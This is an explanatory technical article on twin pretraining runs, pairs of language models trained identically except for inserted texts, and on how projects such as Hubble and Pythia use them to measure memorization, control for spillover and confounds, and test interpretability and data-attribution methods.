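# Twin pretraining runs that differ only in inserted documents: how to build them, score interpretability methods with them, and what they cost

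## What twin pretraining runs are and what they can establish

In twin pretraining runs, an experimenter trains two language models from scratch in the same way, but adds chosen texts to the training data of one. The model trained with the added texts is the perturbed model, and the other is the standard model. Because the experimenter chose what to add, they can attribute a difference between the models to those texts, provided the right controls are in place.

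Researchers build such pairs partly to study memorization and partly to test other methods. Many methods are meant to detect whether a model saw a given document, trace an answer back to the texts behind it, or find and delete a piece of knowledge inside the network. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the correct answers to check these methods against, but a twin pair provides some of them.

Two projects show the range of the design. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) released standard and perturbed models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, also called weights. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) trained 32 much smaller models to track what happened to a single inserted passage.

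### How pretraining works

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and the model begins it with random weights. In each update, called a step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions.

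The loss measures how bad the model's predictions were. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A loss of 3.0 nats means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 5 percent, and a loss of 2.1 nats means about 12 percent. Some papers flip the sign and report log-likelihood, for which higher is better.

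Speck and Shepard's models have 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each training step used 256 rows of 1,024 tokens, so 9,536 steps came to about 2.5 billion tokens per model. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of models on about 300 billion tokens each, in batches of roughly 2.1 million tokens.

Two runs of the same program on the same data can produce different models. The seed, a number the experimenter sets at the start, fixes a run's random choices, which are the starting weights and, in some setups, the data order (the sequence of training examples). During training, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Pythia has 154 per model. If the program also saves the optimizer state (the running averages that the update rule carries from step to step), a researcher can resume training from a checkpoint on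 the same or different data.

### Why researchers usually estimate a document's effect

The direct way to find out how one document affected a finished model is to train the model again without it. This takes a second full run, and testing another document the same way takes a third.

Measuring the effect of individual training examples by retraining takes many runs, even with a small model. *LoRIF* (2026) picked 50 training sequences out of 1,024 and trained a small GPT-2 model once with all the data and once without each of the 50. It repeated this under 50 seeds to average out the randomness, for a total of 2,550 runs. Methods that attribute behavior to data have traditionally required retraining tens to thousands of models, according to *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025). Developers choosing among mixtures of books, code and forum posts face the same problem at a larger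 scale, and *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that they fall back on heuristics and small trial runs.

Most work therefore estimates the effect of a training example instead of measuring it directly. The best-known tool, the influence function, avoids retraining by using the slope and curvature of the loss around the finished weights to approximate how those weights would have differed without one example. The approximation is reliable only if the loss surface is shaped like a bowl and training has reached the bottom. Lesci, Meister and colleagues point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) that language models typically meet neither condition, which can bias the estimates badly.

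Researchers can test an estimate of this kind by retraining the model in a few cases. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study which texts teach a model a point of grammar, then removed one group of texts at a time from the corpus and trained a new model with the same starting weights, data order and settings. It found that removing texts that resemble the test sentences word for word can have little effect on the retrained model. Twin runs with inserted texts add texts instead of removing them, which lets the experimenter choose a text that occurs nowhere else in the corpus and decide how many copies the model gets.

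### The counterfactual and three ways to get at it

The quantity everyone is after has a simple definition:

effect of a text = outcome with the text in training − outcome without it

The outcome can be any score of the model's behavior, such as its log-likelihood on that text or its accuracy on a question the text answers. A single run shows the outcome of training either with the text or without it, so the other outcome is a counterfactual. Medical trials face the same problem, because a patient cannot both receive a drug and go without it, and they use a control group to estimate the missing outcome. Twin runs provide a control model, and good ones also provide a control group of texts.

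That second control consists of zero-copy texts. The experimenter collects a pool of candidate texts, assigns some of them at random to go into the perturbed model's training data, and leaves the others out. Write S for the standard model and P for the perturbed one, I for the inserted texts and Z for the zero-copy texts, and L(P, I) for the perturbed model's average loss on the inserted texts. Three comparisons are then available, each arranged so that a positive number means better prediction thanks to training:

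- Raw gap, perturbed against standard model on the inserted texts: L(S, I) − L(P, I)
- Within-model gap, inserted against zero-copy texts in the perturbed model: L(P, Z) − L(P, I)
- Difference-in-differences: [L(S, I) − L(P, I)] − [L(S, Z) − L(P, Z)]

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the losses come out as follows.

| Invented losses, in nats | Inserted texts | Zero-copy texts |
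|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Perturbed model | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Gap between the models | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The raw gap is 0.9, but the perturbed model also improved by 0.1 on texts that neither model saw. Perhaps the inserted texts were all biographies, and the perturbed model learned something about how biographies are usually written. That 0.1 is spillover, an effect of the inserted texts on the model's handling of texts outside its training data. Subtracting it leaves 0.8 as the effect of training on these particular texts.

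The within-model gap in the example is also 0.8 (2.9 − 2.1), and calculating it doesn't require a standard model. It matches the difference-in-differences only because the standard model has the same loss on both groups. If the inserted group had happened to contain harder texts, with a loss of 3.2 in the standard model and 2.3 in the perturbed one, the within-model gap would shrink to 0.6 while the difference-in-differences stayed at 0.8. Random assignment makes the two groups equally hard on average, which is reliable enough with thousands of texts. With only twenty, the standard model is useful for measuring how much the groups differ in difficulty.

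Real spillover can be much larger than one part in nine. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, worked with OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its training with documents swapped in. (Their pair shares everything before that stage, so it is a twin pair for the final stretch only.) They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair went in. For each document d they computed a gain, the log-likelihood per token under the perturbed model minus that under the standard model:

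gain(d) = log-likelihood of d in P − log-likelihood of d in S

They then averaged gain(inserted) − gain(partner) over the pairs, which is a matched form of the difference-in-differences. The result was 0.0232 nats per token for arXiv papers the model saw once, but arXiv papers it never saw had also gained 0.0421. The raw gap alone would therefore have made the effect of seeing a paper once look nearly three times as large as it was. Most of the inserted material came from arXiv, which may explain why unseen arXiv papers gained more than unseen Wikipedia pages (0.0107) and StackExchange posts (0.0066). Seed differences probably don't explain the gains on unseen text, since two official runs of the same recipe with different seeds differed on such text by only 0.0001 on average. Banaei and colleagues acknowledge that some of the change may come from hardware that does not repeat its calculations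 exactly.

Spillover is a problem only if the question is about particular texts. A researcher who wants to know whether leaked exam questions make a model better at the whole exam needs to measure spillover. In Hubble, perturbed models that had trained on part of a test set mostly did no better than standard models on the zero-copy questions from the same set. They improved slightly on the trivia benchmark PopQA and got worse on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a sentence refers to. Spillover can be negative, so a raw gap can also understate what a model learned from its texts.

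The corrected figure is an average over many texts, and single texts vary widely around it. Across Banaei and colleagues' main set of pairs, the mean effect was 0.0221 and the standard deviation was 0.0309. The figure also comes from inserting all the texts together, and adding one alone might have had a slightly different effect. Finally, an effect is evidence that the inserted text is a cause of the behavior, but there may be other causes. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Rewriting History* about their own experiments, in which they edited training documents and retrained on them. The behavior in question changed, but it plainly had other sources too.

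### What the pair reveals about data, behavior and internals

Everything a twin pair can be used for depends on keeping three kinds of knowledge apart.

The experimenter can be nearly certain about the inserted data, because the records show which texts were added to the perturbed model's training data, how many copies and when. It is harder to be certain that the standard model was never trained on the same texts, because a web-scale corpus may already contain them. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for verbatim overlaps of 40 words or more, but acknowledge that they could have missed shorter or heavily reworded overlaps.

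A model's behavior can be measured, but this establishes less because the result depends on the test. In one comparison in Hubble, the loss on inserted Wikipedia passages showed that the model had trained on them at four copies, while a stricter test, whether the model could continue a passage word for word, showed nothing until sixteen. Neither result is wrong. Wei and colleagues treat all their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized, because a better prompt might reveal more.

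The pair doesn't directly show where in the network a text left its trace, or in what form. Speck and Shepard's experiment suggests that subtracting one model's weights from the other's would mostly measure how much a small early difference grew over thousands of training steps. Inserting one passage moved the final weights 44.1 percent as far as changing the seed did, and the distance was nearly the same whether the passage was fluent prose or random keyboard characters. The large displacement contained no visible record of what the passage said.

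Interpretability methods examine a network's weights and internal signals to explain what it does. Suppose one reports that an inserted fact is stored in a certain layer. Comparing the twins can show whether the perturbed model knows the fact and the standard model does not. Running the method on the standard model can reveal a false positive, since that model has no such fact to find. The comparison can also show whether disabling the layer makes the perturbed model behave like the standard one. But the experimenter chose only the text, and training determined where the model stored the fact, so there is no known location to check the report against. A method that locates facts can therefore be scored only on the behavioral consequences of its claims.

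### Where the idea came from

The formal definition came first, in a form that called for hundreds of models. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted to separate the memorizing of rare texts from the memorizing of phrases that turn up everywhere. Earlier tests, which checked whether a model could recite a string, mainly caught the phrases. Borrowing from Vitaly Feldman's 2020 work on image and other classifiers, they defined the memorization of a document x as

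mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

where performance is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. Training two models per document was out of the question, so they found a way to share. For each of three text collections they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some two million documents. Any given document then fell into the training data of about 100 models and was missing from about 300, and the same 400 models served for every document.

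The measure worked as they had hoped. A news item set entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that were not. Stock-option notices generated from a template scored below 0.04, because models that had not seen a particular notice had seen many like it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still restates the definition as the reference point. But the setup was far from how developers train large models, since each model made 60 passes over its data and a large model commonly makes one. Lesci and colleagues raise a subtler objection, that an average over hundreds of models describes how much that kind of network tends to memorize but doesn't show what any particular model memorized.

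For Pythia, Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public data in the same order. They also released tools to reconstruct every batch, which made it possible to repeat part of a training run with altered data. They took four of the models back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, or 7 percent of training, and retrained them from there on otherwise identical text with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did this from 63 billion tokens before the end, or 21 percent of training.

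The retrained models relied less on gender stereotypes about occupations in WinoBias, a test that asks which person a pronoun refers to. The largest of the four, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favoring the stereotype to favoring its opposite. Results on a second benchmark pointed the same way but were noisy, and the paper doesn't settle whether the noise came from the models or the benchmark. Its lasting contribution was the argument for the method. Comparing models trained on two different corpora would have changed many things at once, and even a different data order might affect bias. The researchers could credit the change to the pronouns only because they resumed training on otherwise identical data in the same order. Nadkarni and colleagues later turned the approach into a general recipe: choose test items on which the model shows the behavior, find the training documents that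 might be responsible, edit them, and retrain from the checkpoint just before them.

Lesci and colleagues then asked how much one could learn with no retraining at all. Their observation was that an ordinary run already contains a kind of experiment. Shuffling decides at random which texts the model meets early, which late, and which end up in a validation set that it never trains on. So they compared two changes over time within one run:

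effect = (score on trained texts now − score just before the model met them) − (score on validation texts now − score at that same earlier point)

This too is a difference-in-differences, a design that economists use to evaluate policies. The arithmetic is the same as in the twin version, but it compares one model at two points in training instead of two models. It assumes that, without training on the trained texts, the model's performance on them would have improved at the same average rate as its performance on the validation texts. It also assumes that a text has no effect before the model trains on it.

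Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, scoring 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences at 96 points in training. Larger models memorized more and retained it longer, while the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorization. By the end of the first pass through the data, much of the earlier memorization was no longer detectable, and the effect was strongest for the last batches. This contradicts the original Pythia paper, which found that a text's position in the training order did not affect whether the model memorized it. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the Pythia team counted only sequences that a model could reproduce exactly, while they measured shifts in probability, which can reveal much weaker memorization.

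Natural randomness from shuffling the training data is inexpensive to use, but it only randomizes when a model sees a text. It doesn't randomize how often the text occurs on the web or how easy it is to predict, and these are hard to separate in ordinary data. A model may be able to recite a sentence because it saw the sentence many times or because the sentence was simple to begin with. Wei and colleagues give this as a reason for building Hubble, for which they randomly assigned each text a number of copies, from 0 to 256.

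## Preparing the texts and inserting them

Before training Hubble, Wei and colleagues chose the texts to insert, drew a copy count for each, removed matching documents from the base corpus, and spliced the copies into training sequences. The procedure mostly worked, but one test set leaked into its own control group, for a reason that anyone building a pair could overlook.

### Choosing the texts

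The base corpus is about 500 billion tokens sampled from DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages. The inserted texts cover three risks of memorization: a model may reproduce copyrighted writing, reveal personal details, or do well on a test because it trained on the answers. A text is useful if researchers can later test the model on it and can tell how a model trained without it would do on the same test.

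For copyright, the team cut 1,000-character passages from Project Gutenberg books, some with more than 5,000 downloads and some with fewer than 100. They expected the models to memorize popular books more easily, since web pages are more likely to discuss them. The 1B models showed no difference, and the 8B models showed only a slight one. The team took more passages from Wikipedia articles written after the base corpus's cutoff date, so the corpus was unlikely to contain them already. They also used two collections of paraphrased sentence pairs. They inserted one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and later checked whether the model gave it a higher probability than the other. A model that saw neither should do so for about half the pairs, so the sentence left out serves as a control.

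For privacy, they generated biographies of fictional people from a template. A program drew a nationality and an occupation from YAGO, a database of real-world facts, and picked a name, birthplace and university to fit the nationality. It then added a random birth date, email address and 32-character identifier. Even the standard models sometimes produced the right nationality from a name alone, because names and countries go together in ordinary text. But a random identifier is practically impossible to guess, so a model that completes one correctly has almost certainly trained on that biography. For naturally written biographies, the team used the opening sentences of European Court of Human Rights case records, which introduce the person bringing the case.

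The chats test something less direct, whether the model can connect a username to a character description that was never inserted. They come from PersonaChat, an existing dataset in which pairs of crowdworkers held conversations while playing assigned characters. Wei and colleagues gave one speaker in each chat a random username and inserted only the conversation. The model did little better than chance at picking the right description out of ten for a given username. The best result for picking the right username for a given description was 34 percent, from an 8B model on chats with 64 copies.

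The test sets include five established benchmarks, among them the trivia set PopQA and the exam collection MMLU, and two that postdate the base corpus. One of the newer sets, MUNCH, tests whether a model can identify the apt version of a metaphorical sentence. It was a poor choice for measuring memorization because the standard models already scored above 96 percent, so training on the answers could hardly raise the score. Running candidate tests on an existing model of similar size would reveal this problem before anyone pays for a training run.

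### Drawing the number of copies

The team randomly assigned each text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, and used only 0, 1, 16 and 256 for the smaller datasets. They settled on this range after trial runs with 1B models, where it produced anything from no measurable memorization to strong memorization. The nonzero levels in the full set increase by a factor of four, so six groups cover a wide range while leaving enough texts in each.

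The groups are deliberately unequal in size. For every text with 256 copies, about 28 have none, 10 have one, 10 have four, five have 16 and two have 64. The table shows the group sizes for a pool with 100 texts at 256 copies.

| Copies per text | Texts in group | Total insertions | Share of insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,800 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8% |
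| 16 | 500 | 8,000 | 16% |
| 64 | 200 | 12,800 | 25% |
| 256 | 100 | 25,600 | 50% |

Half of the pool stays out of training, and the few texts with 256 copies account for half of all insertions. Adding more texts at 256 copies therefore uses much more training data than adding them at the lowest level, which uses almost none.

It is also at the bottom that large groups matter most. The team aimed for more than 1,000 texts at both 0 and 1 copies, a number they got from a power calculation, which estimates how many cases an experiment needs to detect an effect of a given size. For a test that the model passes or fails on each text, the standard error of the pass rate is

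standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of texts. At a pass rate of 50 percent, 1,000 texts give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and 100 texts give one of 5 points. A single copy may raise the pass rate by only a few points, which would be invisible with 100 texts. At 256 copies the model passes nearly every time, and at a pass rate of 98 percent even 100 texts bring the standard error down to 1.4 points.

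### Clearing the base corpus

A text recorded as inserted once may appear five times in the training data if web pages in the base corpus also quote it. Wei and colleagues handled this in two ways, depending on the kind of text.

For longer texts, they removed the matching web pages. To find them, they built an index of the corpus that can look up any exact string of tokens. If a text had 40 tokens or fewer, they searched for all of it. If it was longer, they searched for stretches half its length, each starting a quarter of the text's length after the previous one. For a passage of 200 tokens, these stretches are tokens 1 to 100, 51 to 150, and 101 to 200. They removed 7,540 documents this way, less than 0.002 percent of the corpus.

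Test questions are often so short that many pages match them only by coincidence, and removing all those pages could have shrunk the corpus too much. The team instead dropped any question that appeared word for word in the corpus.

Manual inspection of the matches showed that the search rarely flagged a document wrongly, but not how many real matches it missed. A web page quoting 90 tokens of a 200-token passage would have stayed in the corpus, and so would a close paraphrase. Both twins trained on the cleaned corpus, so anything the search missed is in the standard model's data too. These missed documents can make the text familiar to both models and shrink the gap between them, but they can't easily create a gap.

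### Splicing a text into a training sequence

The training software, GPT-NeoX, joins the documents into one long stream, cuts it into sequences of 2,048 tokens, and shuffles the sequences. Inserting texts before this stage could change where the cuts fall and which sequences end up in the same batch, so the twins would differ in much more than the inserted texts.

Wei and colleagues therefore edited the sequences after the software had fixed their order. For each copy of the text, they chose a sequence from the standard run and inserted the copy between two of its documents, with the usual end-of-document marker on each side. They then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the inserted text. Every other sequence kept its content and position.

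Because of the trimming, the perturbed model trains on slightly less web text than the standard model. The average insertion is 98 tokens long, so an edited sequence loses about 5 percent of its original content. Inserted texts also stay whole, while the software can cut an ordinary document in two at the end of a sequence. This difference is small, since a 98-token document would be cut only about 5 percent of the time. The team never put more than one inserted text into a sequence.

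The original scripts for this work grew into *TokenSmith* (2025), a toolkit from much of the same team for searching, inspecting, sampling and editing training data in the format used by GPT-NeoX and related programs. With Hubble, Wei and colleagues also released the standard and perturbed corpora and files that map each position in the training order to its tokens. Anyone can use these to look up what a model trained on at a given step, which is safer than trusting that the splicing script worked.

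### How large the dose is

Counting every copy, the inserted texts come to 79.9 million tokens in 818,000 sequences. The 100-billion-token run had 48,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, or about 49 million sequences.

| | 100B-token run | 500B-token run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 48,000 | 238,500 |
| Share of tokens from inserted texts | 0.08% | 0.016% |
| Share of sequences with an insertion | 1.67% | 0.34% |
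| Average insertions per batch | 17 | 3.4 |

The shorter run had 17 insertions per batch, so practically every step differed between the twins, even though the inserted documents made up a very small share of the tokens. In the longer run, about one batch in thirty had no insertions, if the insertions fell at random. This matters for comparing the two models step by step, because they were training on different data almost from the first update.

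The dose must still be small enough not to affect the model's general abilities. Wei and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which performance fell noticeably once repeated text made up more than 3 percent of the corpus, and the share in Hubble is far below that. The 1B twins scored about the same on standard benchmarks. For example, after 100 billion tokens, both got 36 percent on a set of difficult science questions, and on an easier set the standard model got 69 percent and the perturbed one 67.

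The useful figure for any one text is how often it recurs. A text with 256 copies appeared about once every 190 steps in the shorter run and about once every 930 steps in the longer one.

### How many copies are enough

The number of copies a text needs depends on the test. With 100 billion training tokens, a single copy improved the perturbed models' accuracy on PopQA and on two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and PIQA. In the sentence pairs, a preference for the inserted version appeared at four copies. At sixteen copies, the 8B model supplied a missing detail from a synthetic biography with nearly 100 percent accuracy when the prompt included most of the rest of the biography.

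Recall was much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. For example, at high copy counts the models could continue a biography with the right random identifier, but they produced a generic sentence when given only the name. An experimenter who tried only the short prompt would have concluded that the models hadn't learned the identifiers. Recall also varied among details from the same document, and occupations were harder to recover than most.

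Corpus size changes all of these thresholds. The 100B and 500B runs used the same texts and the same number of copies, but on nearly every test, memorization increased more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. The results clearly support the direction of the effect, but they are weaker evidence that relative frequency explains it, because the longer run also gave the model more time to forget. An average of about 119,000 steps remained after an insertion in that run, compared with 24,000 in the shorter one. Separating the two explanations would take runs that vary the spacing of the copies while keeping the amount of training after insertion the same.

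When both were trained on the same 500 billion tokens, the 8B model remembered more than the 1B model at the same number of copies of the inserted text, and its memory became measurable at fewer copies. The number of layers had a smaller effect. Among three models with about 1.2 billion parameters, the 32-layer model memorized slightly more than the 16-layer model, and the 8-layer model memorized slightly less.

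Someone planning a pair can't just reuse Hubble's numbers. Sixteen copies may be plenty for an 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens but too few for a 1B model trained on 500 billion. A pilot run at the smaller size is a sensible way to find the range, as it was for Hubble, though larger models will probably need fewer copies than the pilot suggests.

### Whether an early text is still there

When the copies are spread over the whole run, as in the main Hubble models, some of them appear late in training. To test how much this matters, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, with insertions confined to one half or one quarter of training.

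When all the insertions came in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no memory of the texts, even those with 256 copies. Checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps show that the model's memory of the texts rose until the insertions stopped, then faded. When all the insertions came in the last quarter, the final model remembered more than the ordinary perturbed model did. This could be because the insertions were more recent or because they were four times as dense, since the same number were packed into a quarter of the steps.

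If a researcher inserts texts early in training and tests a method only on the final model, the method may be correct to find nothing, because the model may have forgotten the texts. The researcher can avoid this problem by inserting the texts throughout training or late in it, or by keeping the checkpoint from just after the last insertion and confirming that the model at that point has learned the texts.

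A model's failure to recite a text is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems, though. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked sequences that apparently appeared only once in the training data of two open models, Pythia 1B and Amber-7B. They used only text that doesn't compress well, to exclude repetitive strings that a model could continue by following the pattern. At each checkpoint, they prompted the model with 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the real continuation.

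The model never came close to reproducing most sequences. For the minority it did, scores rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall trend toward forgetting. Some sequences that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 of Pythia's training needed fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had supposedly not seen them again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. They propose that the sequence stays encoded in the weights while further training perturbs them, so the model comes close to reproducing the text at some checkpoints and not at others.

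If so, adding random noise to the weights should work as well as training does. They added a little noise to every weight of the earlier checkpoint, repeated this 200 times, and kept the attempt that came closest to the real text. This recovered latent sequences. It failed on sequences the model had been trained on but never reproduced, and on sequences it hadn't yet been trained on. Drawing 200 answers from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness didn't recover the latent sequences, so the number of tries alone doesn't explain the result.

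The model may have seen these texts more than once. Duan and colleagues excluded any sequence that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another training example, but this filter can miss near-copies. Two of their published examples are an automated message from an Ubuntu chat channel and a website's legal disclaimer, and texts like these circulate in many slightly different versions. A twin pair would allow a cleaner test, in which one could apply the same noise to both twins and look for randomly generated texts that were inserted once and others that were never inserted. If the noise recovers only the single-copy texts, and only in the perturbed model, near-copies can't be the reason.

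Measuring the loss is a simpler precaution. Latent sequences had a noticeably lower loss than sequences the model hadn't learned, even when it couldn't recite them. Hubble's timing runs included the loss on inserted passages, so the evidence of fading in those runs doesn't come from recitation alone. But Wei and colleagues didn't try adding noise, and their final models may retain something their tests couldn't detect.

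### Exact copies or paraphrases

A model that sees a text repeated word for word learns the wording, but may not learn the information in it. To compare these two kinds of learning, Wei and colleagues trained a 1B and an 8B model on 100 billion tokens in which the synthetic biographies and the MMLU questions appeared in varied wording. For a text assigned 16 copies, for example, they inserted 16 different paraphrases. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers accepted a biography only if a program found all of the person's details in it.

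For the biographies, whether exact copies or paraphrases worked better depended on the prompt. When the prompt supplied everything except one detail, in the original wording, the 8B model trained on exact copies picked the right answer 100 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the one trained on paraphrases. When the prompt gave only a name, the 8B model trained on paraphrases did better at high copy counts. Varied wording seems to have linked the facts to the person and not just to the preceding words. The 1B model trained on paraphrases couldn't write out the details from a name at all, so the benefit may depend on model size.

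Paraphrasing the exam questions removed the effect. Both models scored no better than guessing on the original MMLU questions, even those they had trained on in many different wordings. Exact copies of WinoGrande items also failed to help when the test used a different format. Wei and colleagues inserted some items as multiple-choice questions and others as complete sentences with the blank filled in. Training on the multiple-choice version did not make a model more accurate at comparing the completed sentences, and its accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

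WinoGrande's items also come in nearly identical pairs with opposite answers. The team inserted only one item from each pair, then tested the perturbed model on the other. The model did worse on these than on items with no inserted partner, presumably because it had learned the inserted sentence along with its answer, which is wrong for the other item.

The right form therefore depends on what the pair is for. Exact copies suit a method meant to detect or trace a particular document. Paraphrased biographies are better for a method meant to find a fact, since a model can complete a memorized sentence without being able to use the fact in other contexts. In either case, the plan should specify the test format from the start, because a perturbed model that fails a test in an unfamiliar format may still have memorized the text.

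### When the zero-copy texts are not a clean control

ELLie, one of the two newer test sets, tests ellipsis, in which a sentence leaves out words that the reader has to fill in. The standard models got almost none of it right. Surprisingly, the perturbed models scored above 50 percent on the items with zero copies.

Wei and colleagues found that many ELLie items share the same first sentence and differ only in the second. Their duplicate check didn't remove these items because no two were identical as a whole. The random draw then treated each item as a separate text, so one could get 16 copies while another with the same first sentence got none. The perturbed model had then trained on most of the second item's words without training on the item itself. They concluded that ELLie is unusable for studying dilution.

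Comparison with the standard model made the failure easy to see. In the perturbed model alone, the zero-copy items would have looked like an ordinary baseline, and the small gap between them and the inserted items would have suggested that the model had memorized little. The difference-in-differences estimate is also wrong here, because the improvement it subtracts as spillover came largely from memorizing the shared sentences, which is part of what the experiment was meant to measure.

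One fix is to draw a single copy count for each family of related texts, so that all the ELLie items with the same first sentence are inserted together or left out together. Another is to insert one member of each family and keep the rest out of the control group, as the team did with WinoGrande. Either way, there are fewer independent texts than total texts, so the power calculation should use the number of families.

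The synthetic biographies show a milder problem. The perturbed models gave a higher probability than the standard models even to biographies that were never inserted. This is ordinary spillover from the inserted biographies, which use the same template and follow the same patterns, such as which universities go with which countries. It can't come from shared sentences about a particular person, because the people are different. Subtracting the gain on the biographies that were never inserted corrects for it.

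With both ELLie and the biographies, the model improves on texts it never saw, and no formula can tell the two cases apart. Someone has to read a sample of the zero-copy texts next to their closest matches among the inserted ones and decide whether they share style or content. The unguessable details help here too, because familiarity with the template can make a biography as a whole more likely but can't help a model produce a random identifier.

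### Whether the insertions interfere with one another

Hubble's perturbed models combine many experiments in one training run, which saves a great deal of computing, but the inserted texts might affect one another. Repeating a test question 256 times might weaken the model's memory of a biography or strengthen its memory of a similar passage. The results for each kind of text would then depend on the other inserted texts.

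To check, Wei and colleagues trained three 1B models on 100 billion tokens, one with only the copyright texts, one with only the private data and one with only the test sets. Each closely matched the full perturbed model on its own kind of text. This is good evidence that results for a whole domain don't depend on the other two domains, at least at this size.

It is weaker evidence about texts within a domain, because those were inserted together in all of these models. The ELLie items strongly affected one another, and the test-set-only model would have reproduced that problem. Matching averages also don't rule out that some individual texts gained from the presence of others while some lost. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that mapping all such effects would be impractical, and they limit their claim to domains. Nobody has checked for these effects between single documents, so a method that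 makes claims about single documents can't rely on their result.

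## Keeping everything else equal, and what still differs

Averaging over thousands of randomly assigned texts can cancel out many small differences between two training runs. Claims about a single document don't have the benefit of that averaging, so the two runs must be identical except for the document. Even then, the finished models' weights can end up far apart for reasons unrelated to the document's content. Speck and Shepard measured this by changing one row of text in one batch and tracking the effects to the end of training.

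### What has to match

| What must match | What happens otherwise | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The models develop different internal arrangements | Compare the weights before the first step |
| Data order | Most batches differ, not only the edited ones | Compare the tokens in each batch |
| Batch shape and number of GPUs | The program adds up the gradient in different groupings | Compare configuration files and job records |
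| Learning-rate schedule | The same text moves the weights by a different amount | Compare the logged learning rate at each step |
| Software | An update may change an algorithm or its random numbers | Use one version of the code and one container image |
| Hardware and number format | Results round differently | Use the same GPU model, precision and deterministic routines |

Speck and Shepard's seed fixed both the starting weights and the data order. Insertion code can undo this if it draws random numbers from the training program's generator, because every later random choice then changes. Choosing the insertion positions before training avoids the problem.

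Data order is the easiest item for outsiders to check because records of it are published. EleutherAI's page for one retrained Pythia model, *pythia 160m seed1*, links to index files that reproduce the order of the training data for ten seeds.

Twin runs need the same learning-rate schedule as well as the same text in the same order. Hubble's 100-billion-token corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of its larger corpus, so at step 48,000 the longer standard run has covered the same text as the shorter one. By then the learning rate, which scales each update, has fallen to a tenth of its peak in the shorter run but is still above 90 percent of its peak in the longer run, because that schedule stretches over five times as many steps. Comparing those two checkpoints would mix the effect of the schedule with the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

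### Why two identical runs can diverge

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. The bf16 format, common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two ones first and then adding 256 gives 258. Training programs use more precise formats for many of their sums, which makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

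A GPU splits a large sum among thousands of threads and combines their partial results. In some routines, each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, and the finishing order varies from run to run. Some libraries also time several versions of a routine at startup and keep the fastest, which may differ between runs.

Training on many GPUs adds a stage in which the GPUs combine the gradients that each computed for its share of the batch. Wei and colleagues used 32 GPUs for the 1B Hubble models and 64 for the 8B ones. They report accumulating gradients in bf16 and combining them across GPUs in full precision. Changing the number of GPUs would change how the program groups the sum, even if every routine were deterministic.

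Speck and Shepard found a harmless case of hardware-dependent rounding when they recomputed a loss measure on a different model of GPU, with a slightly different software version. The results, around 0.12 nats, differed by at most 0.000000014. In an evaluation, such an error affects only one number. But each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a rounding difference changes later gradients and can grow over thousands of steps.

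Researchers can prevent this by using routines that add numbers in a fixed order and by keeping the hardware and batch layout the same. Such routines are sometimes slower. A cheaper alternative is to accept the differences and measure them by training the standard model twice with the same settings and scoring the two copies against each other.

### Comparing the weights before the first insertion

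The strictest check is to save a checkpoint from each run just before the first insertion and compare the weights bit for bit. An easy way to do this is to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the data that practically always change if a single bit changes. The hashes should be calculated from the weight values, not the whole checkpoint files, since two files can contain the same weights but different dates or file paths.

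Speck and Shepard inserted their text at step 200 and hashed the weights at step 199. For each of the eight seeds, all four models had the same hash, and no two seeds shared a hash. They had split the runs between two machines, so the agreement didn't depend on using just one.

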